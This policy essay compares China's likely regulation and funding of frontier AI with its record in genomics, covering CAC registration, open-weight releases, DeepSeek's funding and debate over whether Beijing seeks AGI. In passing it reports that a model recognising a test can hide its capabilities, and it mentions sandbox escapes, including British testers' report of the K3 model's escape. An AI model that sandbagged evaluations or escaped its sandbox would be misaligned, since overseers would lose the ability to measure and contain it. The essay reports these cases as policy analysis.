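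Some observers think China already has the procedure it would need to control the release of dangerous models. In the title of Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026), the "Mythos moment" is when a Chinese company builds a model as good at hacking as Mythos. The CAC can already refuse or delay a public service, and companies are used to applying. TC260 would only have to add tests for dangerous abilities. China has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence figure in Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), but only about a dozen companies could plausibly build a model this dangerous, so the extra work would be manageable.

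The first doubt is whether the tests would work. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, points to a lack of reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities. Officials who have spent years checking chatbots for political content would need different skills to judge a model's knowledge of viruses. TC260 itself warns that a model that recognises a test can hide its capabilities.

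Registration also applies at the wrong stage for some dangers, because it leaves out models that a company uses only internally or sells only abroad. It is also unclear whether posting weights on an American website counts as a public service in China. K3's weights were already public when British testers reported the escape, whatever checks the model went through in July.

Legal scholars have proposed a separate check for open models. Cheung and Wang describe a three-tier plan by Chen Bing of Nankai University. Developers would register ordinary models. Frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls. Models that bear on national security would stay closed or be released openly only within strict limits. By late July, a commentary account run by state television was explaining similar ideas to the public, but these ideas are not law. China did issue new export controls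 on AI in October 2026, though Concordia AI judged that they would not end open-weight releases.

Beijing also has reasons to keep models open. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, writes that open models win attention and goodwill abroad and challenge expensive American rivals. He argues that officials can stop releases whenever they choose but have not decided where to set the limit. They may also feel that they have time, because if Chinese models trail American ones by about six months, the Americans will probably meet new dangers first. Relying on that lag is reasonable for accidents inside a laboratory but less so for misuse, because a criminal who can't get Mythos may settle for a slightly weaker model that he can download.

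### How this compares with genomics

| | Gene editing around 2018 | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Official warning before a disaster | 2003 guidelines, not binding | Frameworks of 2024 to 2026, not binding |
| Government check before the public is exposed | None for hospital trials | Registration since 2023, mainly for content |
| Control of the research itself | Ethics committee in each institution | Company ethics committee, with an outside panel for some projects |
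| Specific penalty for the most dangerous act | None until 2021 | None |
| Who brought a problem to light | Journalists | British testers, in K3's case |

China has given early warning of a technology's risks before. Its 2003 ban on implanting edited embryos failed because it carried no real penalty, and Framework 3.0 has roughly the same weakness on loss of control.

Registration is a bigger change because the Cyberspace Administration of China has to see a chatbot before the public can use it, while nobody in government had to see He Jiankui's project before he implanted the gene-edited embryos. If regulators learn to test for dangerous abilities, they will not have to build a system from nothing after something goes wrong, as health officials did.

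Officials also now learn from accidents abroad. TC260 added sandbox escapes to its framework within about two months of the OpenAI incident, without waiting for a similar incident in China. Order 818 came more than seven years after the gene-edited babies, though the two are not strictly comparable because guidance is much quicker to write than law.

### What might a Chinese AI scandal trigger?

Chinese officials have not announced what they would do if criminals modified a Chinese open-weight model and used it to shut down hospitals in several Chinese cities, so any answer is an inference from the genomics record.

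After a major incident, the CAC would probably order the developer to suspend its service and withdraw the weights within days, much as national officials stopped He Jiankui's research in three days. Investigators would look for individuals to blame. With no offence written for the case, prosecutors would probably use an existing one, such as damaging computer systems. Within weeks, officials could also quietly tell other companies to hold back the weights of their strongest models. Webster reports that Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks a major incident could well lead Beijing to stop the most advanced open releases, but not all of them.

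Binding rules would take longer, but probably not seven years, because the three-tier plan and several drafts of an AI law already exist. The better precedent is the Biosecurity Law, which legislators adopted 23 months after the news of the gene-edited babies. The state would very likely keep funding AI throughout.

China's response would depend heavily on who knew about the incident. An AI escape that stayed inside a company's data centre might bring only a small fine, as the girl's death in Shanghai did at first. If the attack hit other countries, Beijing might share less information, as it did when foreign investigators asked about the origins of Covid-19. Webster also draws a parallel with Covid-19 when he discusses the damage to China's reputation.

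One part of the 2018 response would not work for open-weight AI models. He Jiankui's experiments ended when he stopped, but copies of a released model would remain on computers around the world, and an order from Beijing could only prevent the next release.

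## How far does the comparison hold?

Genomics is a useful guide to how China would scale frontier AI only if the two industries are alike in the ways that matter. They differ greatly in size, and also in who runs the leading companies, how many people use the product and how much the military cares about it. Analysts also disagree about whether Beijing wants what the AI companies want.

### A hundred times the money

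In 2009, China Development Bank offered BGI 10 billion yuan, then worth about $1.5 billion. DeepSeek raised about ten times as much in a single round in October 2026. Early reports put the total at around $15 billion (Gonzalez, 2026, *China's AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B*), and later ones at 105.5 billion yuan, or nearly $16 billion (Yicai Global, 2026, *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*). DeepSeek has not confirmed any figure. American prices have risen by roughly half since 2010, so the ratio is about seven after adjusting for inflation.

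But BGI is known to have drawn only 600 million yuan of its credit line, and DeepSeek's round was more than 170 times that. Even after adjusting for inflation, the round was probably more than 100 times as large.

DeepSeek's funding also leaves it in a much weaker position than BGI's loan left BGI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a US congressional committee in April that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 (Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). DeepSeek's whole round would cover about nine days of that. The comparison somewhat overstates the gap because some of the American spending is for ordinary cloud services, but Alibaba, one of China's richest AI developers, plans to spend only about $53 billion over three years. The gap also seems to be growing, since in March Luong cited a forecast of just over $400 billion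 for the same four companies in 2026, with Chinese spending flat.

A tenfold difference would not weaken the comparison much, because Chinese state institutions can commit larger sums. In January 2025 the Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years for AI and related industries, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk. That is a hundred times BGI's credit line, but it is an announced sum and also covers robots, biomanufacturing and new materials. Chan mentions a new $138 billion national venture capital fund whose main targets include AI-powered robots.

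In 2010 a single loan could make a Chinese company the world's largest in sequencing. No single Chinese loan or fund could do that in AI because the difference in scale is a hundredfold. The entire national AI fund equals about five days of the four American companies' spending. China would have to compete with less computing power for years.

Larger sums also involve more senior officials in the decisions. Shenzhen and one policy bank could back BGI without much attention from national leaders. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in DigiChina's essay collection *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) that planners in Beijing took more control of where new computing centres go after local governments built many half-empty ones.

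Predictions about regulators depend less on money. In the same collection, Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, notes that the planners now openly endorse "trigger-based regulation", in which officials let a new technology develop and step in when a concrete risk appears. This is very close to the event-driven reform that followed the gene-edited babies, except that it is now stated policy. The relevant chapter covers both biopharmaceuticals and AI in robots, and Zhang thinks Beijing has been similarly permissive with generative AI. A legal method that officials apply to both fields is stronger evidence than a resemblance between two scandals. AI doesn't fit the approach completely, though, because chatbots have to pass a government check before release.

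### Who leads, and who depends on the result

BGI spent several years inside the Chinese Academy of Sciences and later ran the national gene bank. Most leading AI developers, by contrast, have been private technology companies from the start, and there are more of them every year. In *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* (October 2026), Osawa asked American readers to imagine Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash all building their own language models. Yu's phrase "managed pluralism", from *China's Approach to AI* (2026), suits a market where many companies compete within limits set by the state.

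The state therefore depends less on any one AI company than it did on BGI, which operated a national collection that officials could not easily move elsewhere. If officials fell out with DeepSeek, they could turn to Alibaba or Moonshot. They can therefore treat a single company harshly more easily, but a policy that hurt all of them would still harm the state. The planners also want companies to lead. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, notes in the DigiChina collection that the planners promise leading companies "greater autonomy" in choosing technical methods for state-funded projects.

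AI also moves faster than genomics did. MGI needed twelve years from BGI's Illumina order to overtake Illumina in new Chinese installations. DeepSeek had no outside investors until 2026, and Yicai Global puts its value after the October funding round at 615.5 billion yuan, or about $92 billion. Regulators have sped up too. China's rules on generative AI took effect nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, while the science ministry took 17 years to punish anyone for exporting genetic data. So the order of events in genomics is a better guide to AI than the exact delays. Even a quick law could come late, since Moonshot could release about four major models in the 23 months that the Biosecurity Law took.

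The military has a much larger interest in AI than it had in sequencing. BGI worked with military researchers on its prenatal tests, but genomics was never central to how the army planned to fight. According to Janes, a defence publisher, the 2026 plan prioritises the army's move towards "intelligentised" warfare, with AI and autonomous systems. AI has also become more important politically. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, up from six in the previous one. The comparison with genomics probably understates how secretive officials would be about an AI accident, and it may also understate how far they would go to control researchers, as the travel limits suggest.

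Ordinary people use AI far more directly than genomics. About 8 million women had taken BGI's prenatal tests by 2021, usually once per pregnancy. China's official internet statistics agency counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, up from 249 million six months earlier. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Chinese officials are focused on widespread use that they can monitor and steer.

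Such wide use would affect how officials respond to a scandal. They were able to stop He Jiankui's research in three days partly because nobody else depended on it. By early 2025, ChinaTalk noted, companies had built DeepSeek's models into products from WeChat to air conditioners. Suspending a model that hospitals and government offices rely on could cause a second crisis, so officials might instead switch off one function or order an urgent repair. They would still be likely to fully suspend a new or little-used model within days.

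### Does Beijing want human-level AI?

Genomics is a better precedent for AI if China's leaders mainly want factories, hospitals and offices to use the technology, because the state valued sequencing mostly for its uses in medicine and industry. It would be a poor precedent if they are determined to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can match or beat people at most mental tasks. In that case, they might take over the leading companies and pool their chips.

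#### The case for a national push

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* traces the goal of AGI to the 2017 national AI plan. It describes a "new national system" in which the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn breakthroughs into products. On this reading, spreading AI through the economy and pursuing AGI support each other.

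Much of the evidence comes from local governments. In 2020 Beijing's city government and the science ministry backed a new institute for general AI, directed by Zhu Songchun, who had returned from the University of California, Los Angeles. In 2023 the city adopted measures to pool computing power and explore new routes to AGI. Anhui province had a three-year plan, and Shanghai listed branches of AGI research in April 2025. That month Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, to win the advantage in AI.

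Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025), in *Wuhan's AI Development*, argue that outsiders may be watching the wrong part of China's AI effort. State institutes in Wuhan are connecting AI to factories and public services, and Zhu's team has built a simulated society with millions of artificial residents. The researchers hope that AI will become more general by learning from these surroundings, while American companies rely more on larger training runs. If they are right, counting the chips in giant clusters would miss some of China's progress. BGI's research arm also uses Wuhan's computing centres to map gene activity in tissue, so genomics and AI sometimes share machines.

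#### The case for spreading AI through the economy

Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI, even though companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about it. ChinaTalk held a debate on this in early 2025 and judged that the sceptic had won. One of the sceptic's best points was that the industry ministry, MIIT, had listed AGI in a funding round, but the target for its projects was data centres of only 1,024 chips, when leading American clusters already had around 100,000. An earlier national "megaproject" on AI had spent about $300 million on dozens of small research projects.

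Part of the disagreement comes from translation. The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, a much more modest idea. Luong says official documents use it for broadly capable systems without claiming that they equal human intelligence. The Politburo used the term in 2023, and a *People's Daily* article later explained it as AI that can do many tasks. The Jamestown article usually translates it as AGI. It also quotes the term from the 2017 plan, then says policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using it.

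The 2026 plan partly supports each side. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls it the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. If so, the Jamestown article is wrong to treat AGI as a goal already settled in the State Council's August 2025 plan for spreading AI. But according to Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute, writing in the DigiChina collection, the planners only promised to "explore" AGI.

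In Euclera's translation, the planners reserve "unconventional measures" for a list that includes chips, basic software, machine tools and biomanufacturing. AI appears in a separate section on frontier science, beside quantum technology and biotechnology. Only one of the breakthroughs that section targets mentions general intelligence, and it is listed under brain research. This fits Hannas and colleagues' point that China is trying several routes to it.

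Readers have interpreted this plan quite differently. Caixin's commentary *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) found the tone on AI "remarkably subdued". Arcesati, in *China’s next five-year bet on AI*, expected a big bet with a good deal of hype. German Marshall Fund's *China’s Next Technology Push* emphasises the use of AI across the economy. All three can be right, because a plan can mention AI 52 times without making AGI a priority.

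China's chip effort is the closest thing it has to a crash programme, and Chan compares it to the Manhattan Project. If it succeeded, AI developers would benefit, whatever the planners think of AGI.

#### What the 2026 investments add

ChinaTalk said in early 2025 that it would reconsider if the government or major investors began concentrating resources and changed their tone, and some of that has happened. The sceptic had argued that no major Chinese AI start-up was worth more than $3.3 billion, apart from DeepSeek, whose value was a guess. That is now badly out of date. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, repeatedly told investors in May that he was pursuing AGI, according to Jiang, and state-linked investors still bought in.

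Still, an investor can hope to profit from a company without sharing its founder's ambition. DeepSeek's state-linked investors got no say over its direction. State money also went to other model developers and to robot makers, whereas a crash programme would probably concentrate its funding more. The investments show that officials are comfortable with private companies pursuing AGI, but they are weak evidence that officials are directing the effort.

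The evidence as a whole favours Chan's view, though it also suggests that Beijing is keeping the AGI option open. But Luong calls it an open question whether China prefers this approach or is making the best of a chip shortage. The answer should become clearer as Chinese factories produce more AI chips. If officials distribute those chips among many users, they probably do prefer to spread AI widely. The shortage was probably holding them back if they concentrate the chips instead. Triolo notes that the planners also intend to explore building "ultra-large" computing clusters, so the approach could change before 2030.

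### Would another Chinese industry be a better guide?

CSET compares BGI with Huawei, which became dominant in 5G, but other comparisons are possible. China's best-known technology projects worked in different ways and have different implications for AI.

| Precedent | What the state did | What it predicts for AI | How genomics differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei and 5G | Lent heavily to support a private company's sales abroad | A few champions win foreign markets, then face bans | MGI was still a small player abroad when the United States restricted it |
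| National chip fund | Took large stakes from 2014 and kept paying through losses | The state becomes a leading owner | State investors held minority stakes in BGI and MGI |
| Electric cars | Subsidised buyers and let many makers compete | A price war, then strong exporters | Most of the early support went to one company |
| Nuclear weapons | Ran one secret programme, which tested a bomb in 1964 | A pooled national laboratory with closed models | BGI worked openly with foreign scientists |

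The electric car industry seems the best comparison for companies that make AI models. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated that Chinese government support for the industry totalled about $231 billion between 2009 and 2023. Dozens of carmakers competed on price, and survivors such as BYD became major exporters. Luong reports that Beijing also subsidises people's access to AI models and the purchase of model licences, much as it subsidised car buyers. But a cheap car can sell well without being the best in the world, and businesses may be less willing to accept a weaker model for difficult work.

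The chip fund is a better guide than genomics to ownership and hardware, and its third phase supplied nearly all the money in the national AI fund. Its history also includes a corruption case, something largely missing from the genomics record and more relevant as the state puts more money into AI. In 2022 Chinese investigators detained several people who had run the fund, on suspicion of corruption.

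Huawei's history suggests that Western governments will restrict successful Chinese AI companies. But restrictions may hurt these companies less than they hurt Huawei, because anyone can download an open-weight model, while phone companies have to buy and install network equipment. A company that sells access to a closed model would be more exposed.

The nuclear programme is the worst fit for what is publicly known about AI models. ChinaTalk notes that Xi has praised this kind of mobilisation, often called "two bombs, one satellite", in general terms but has not applied it to AGI. However, a secret programme would be designed to leave little public evidence. Reuters needed unnamed sources to report that a Shenzhen laboratory had built a prototype of the most advanced kind of chip-printing machine. A giant AI cluster would be harder to hide because it needs large buildings and a lot of electricity,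 but a smaller project could go unnoticed.

Genomics remains the most useful of the five precedents for predicting how officials would handle AI's dangers, because it is the only one that offers much evidence about consent, research ethics or laboratory accidents. Cars and chips are better guides to funding.

### The limits of one case

Laplace's rule of succession, a formula from probability theory, shows how little a single case can prove. Suppose a forecaster thinks a pattern is equally likely to have any frequency among Chinese industries, from never to always. After seeing the pattern in s of n industries, the forecaster should put the chance that the next one shows it at (s + 1)/(n + 2). If the pattern is state funding that lasts more than a decade, genomics alone gives a 2/3 chance that AI will follow it. If chips and electric cars also show the pattern, the chance rises to 4/5.

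The comparison is skewed because people study BGI for how large it grew. China has also backed a home-grown passenger jet since 2008, and it still flies on imported engines. Comparing AI only with sequencing and electric cars would therefore overrate the state's methods. A fair test would start with every industry that received similar help, including those that failed, and nobody seems to have done that for this question.

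The patterns in the genomics record, across funding, staff, data and safety, are also weaker evidence together than they seem, because they come from the same country in the same years, and often from the same company.

Hindsight makes BGI's rise look more planned than it was. If Illumina's bid for Complete Genomics had won, or if the American committee had blocked BGI's bid, sequencers might have served here as an example of lasting dependence. A reasonable forecaster in 2010 might also have expected BGI's 128 machines to keep it ahead for much longer than they did.

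Many of the English-language sources were written to influence American policy. CSET's article on Huawei and BGI says that most shareholders in BGI and MGI have ties to the Communist Party, which sounds like state control, but CSET's later ownership study found that insiders, especially Wang Jian, held most of the shares it had traced. The article also says the 2010 bank funding paid for 112 sequencers, while Illumina announced 128.

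The debate over AI has similar problems. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American companies cited the Chinese threat to argue for larger military budgets and won government contracts. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. He may have meant government spending, but by the estimates Luong cites, four American companies outspent China's main cloud providers roughly nine to one in 2025. Writers who play down the race can have a policy in mind too. Chan was arguing that export controls are only a partial solution, which is easier to argue if Beijing is not racing for AGI. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* is just as much an argument as the account of a race that it calls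 a "misleading narrative".

Official Chinese sources are biased in more than one direction. Researchers and local governments have reason to exaggerate, because calling a project AGI can help it get subsidies. MIIT grouped AGI with humanoid robots and the metaverse. Much of the evidence for a national push consists of announcements by groups with this incentive, including the Wuhan institutes' descriptions of their own work. National officials speaking to foreigners, however, have reason to sound relaxed. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that China would not join in "unrestrained international competition", which could be sincere policy or diplomacy.

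The safest facts are those that sources with opposing interests accept. AidData, CSET and BGI's supplier, Illumina, all agree that BGI made an exceptionally large purchase of American sequencers in 2010. BGI and its critics also agree that the takeover of Complete Genomics mattered a great deal. The sources do not agree that Beijing planned BGI's rise from the start.
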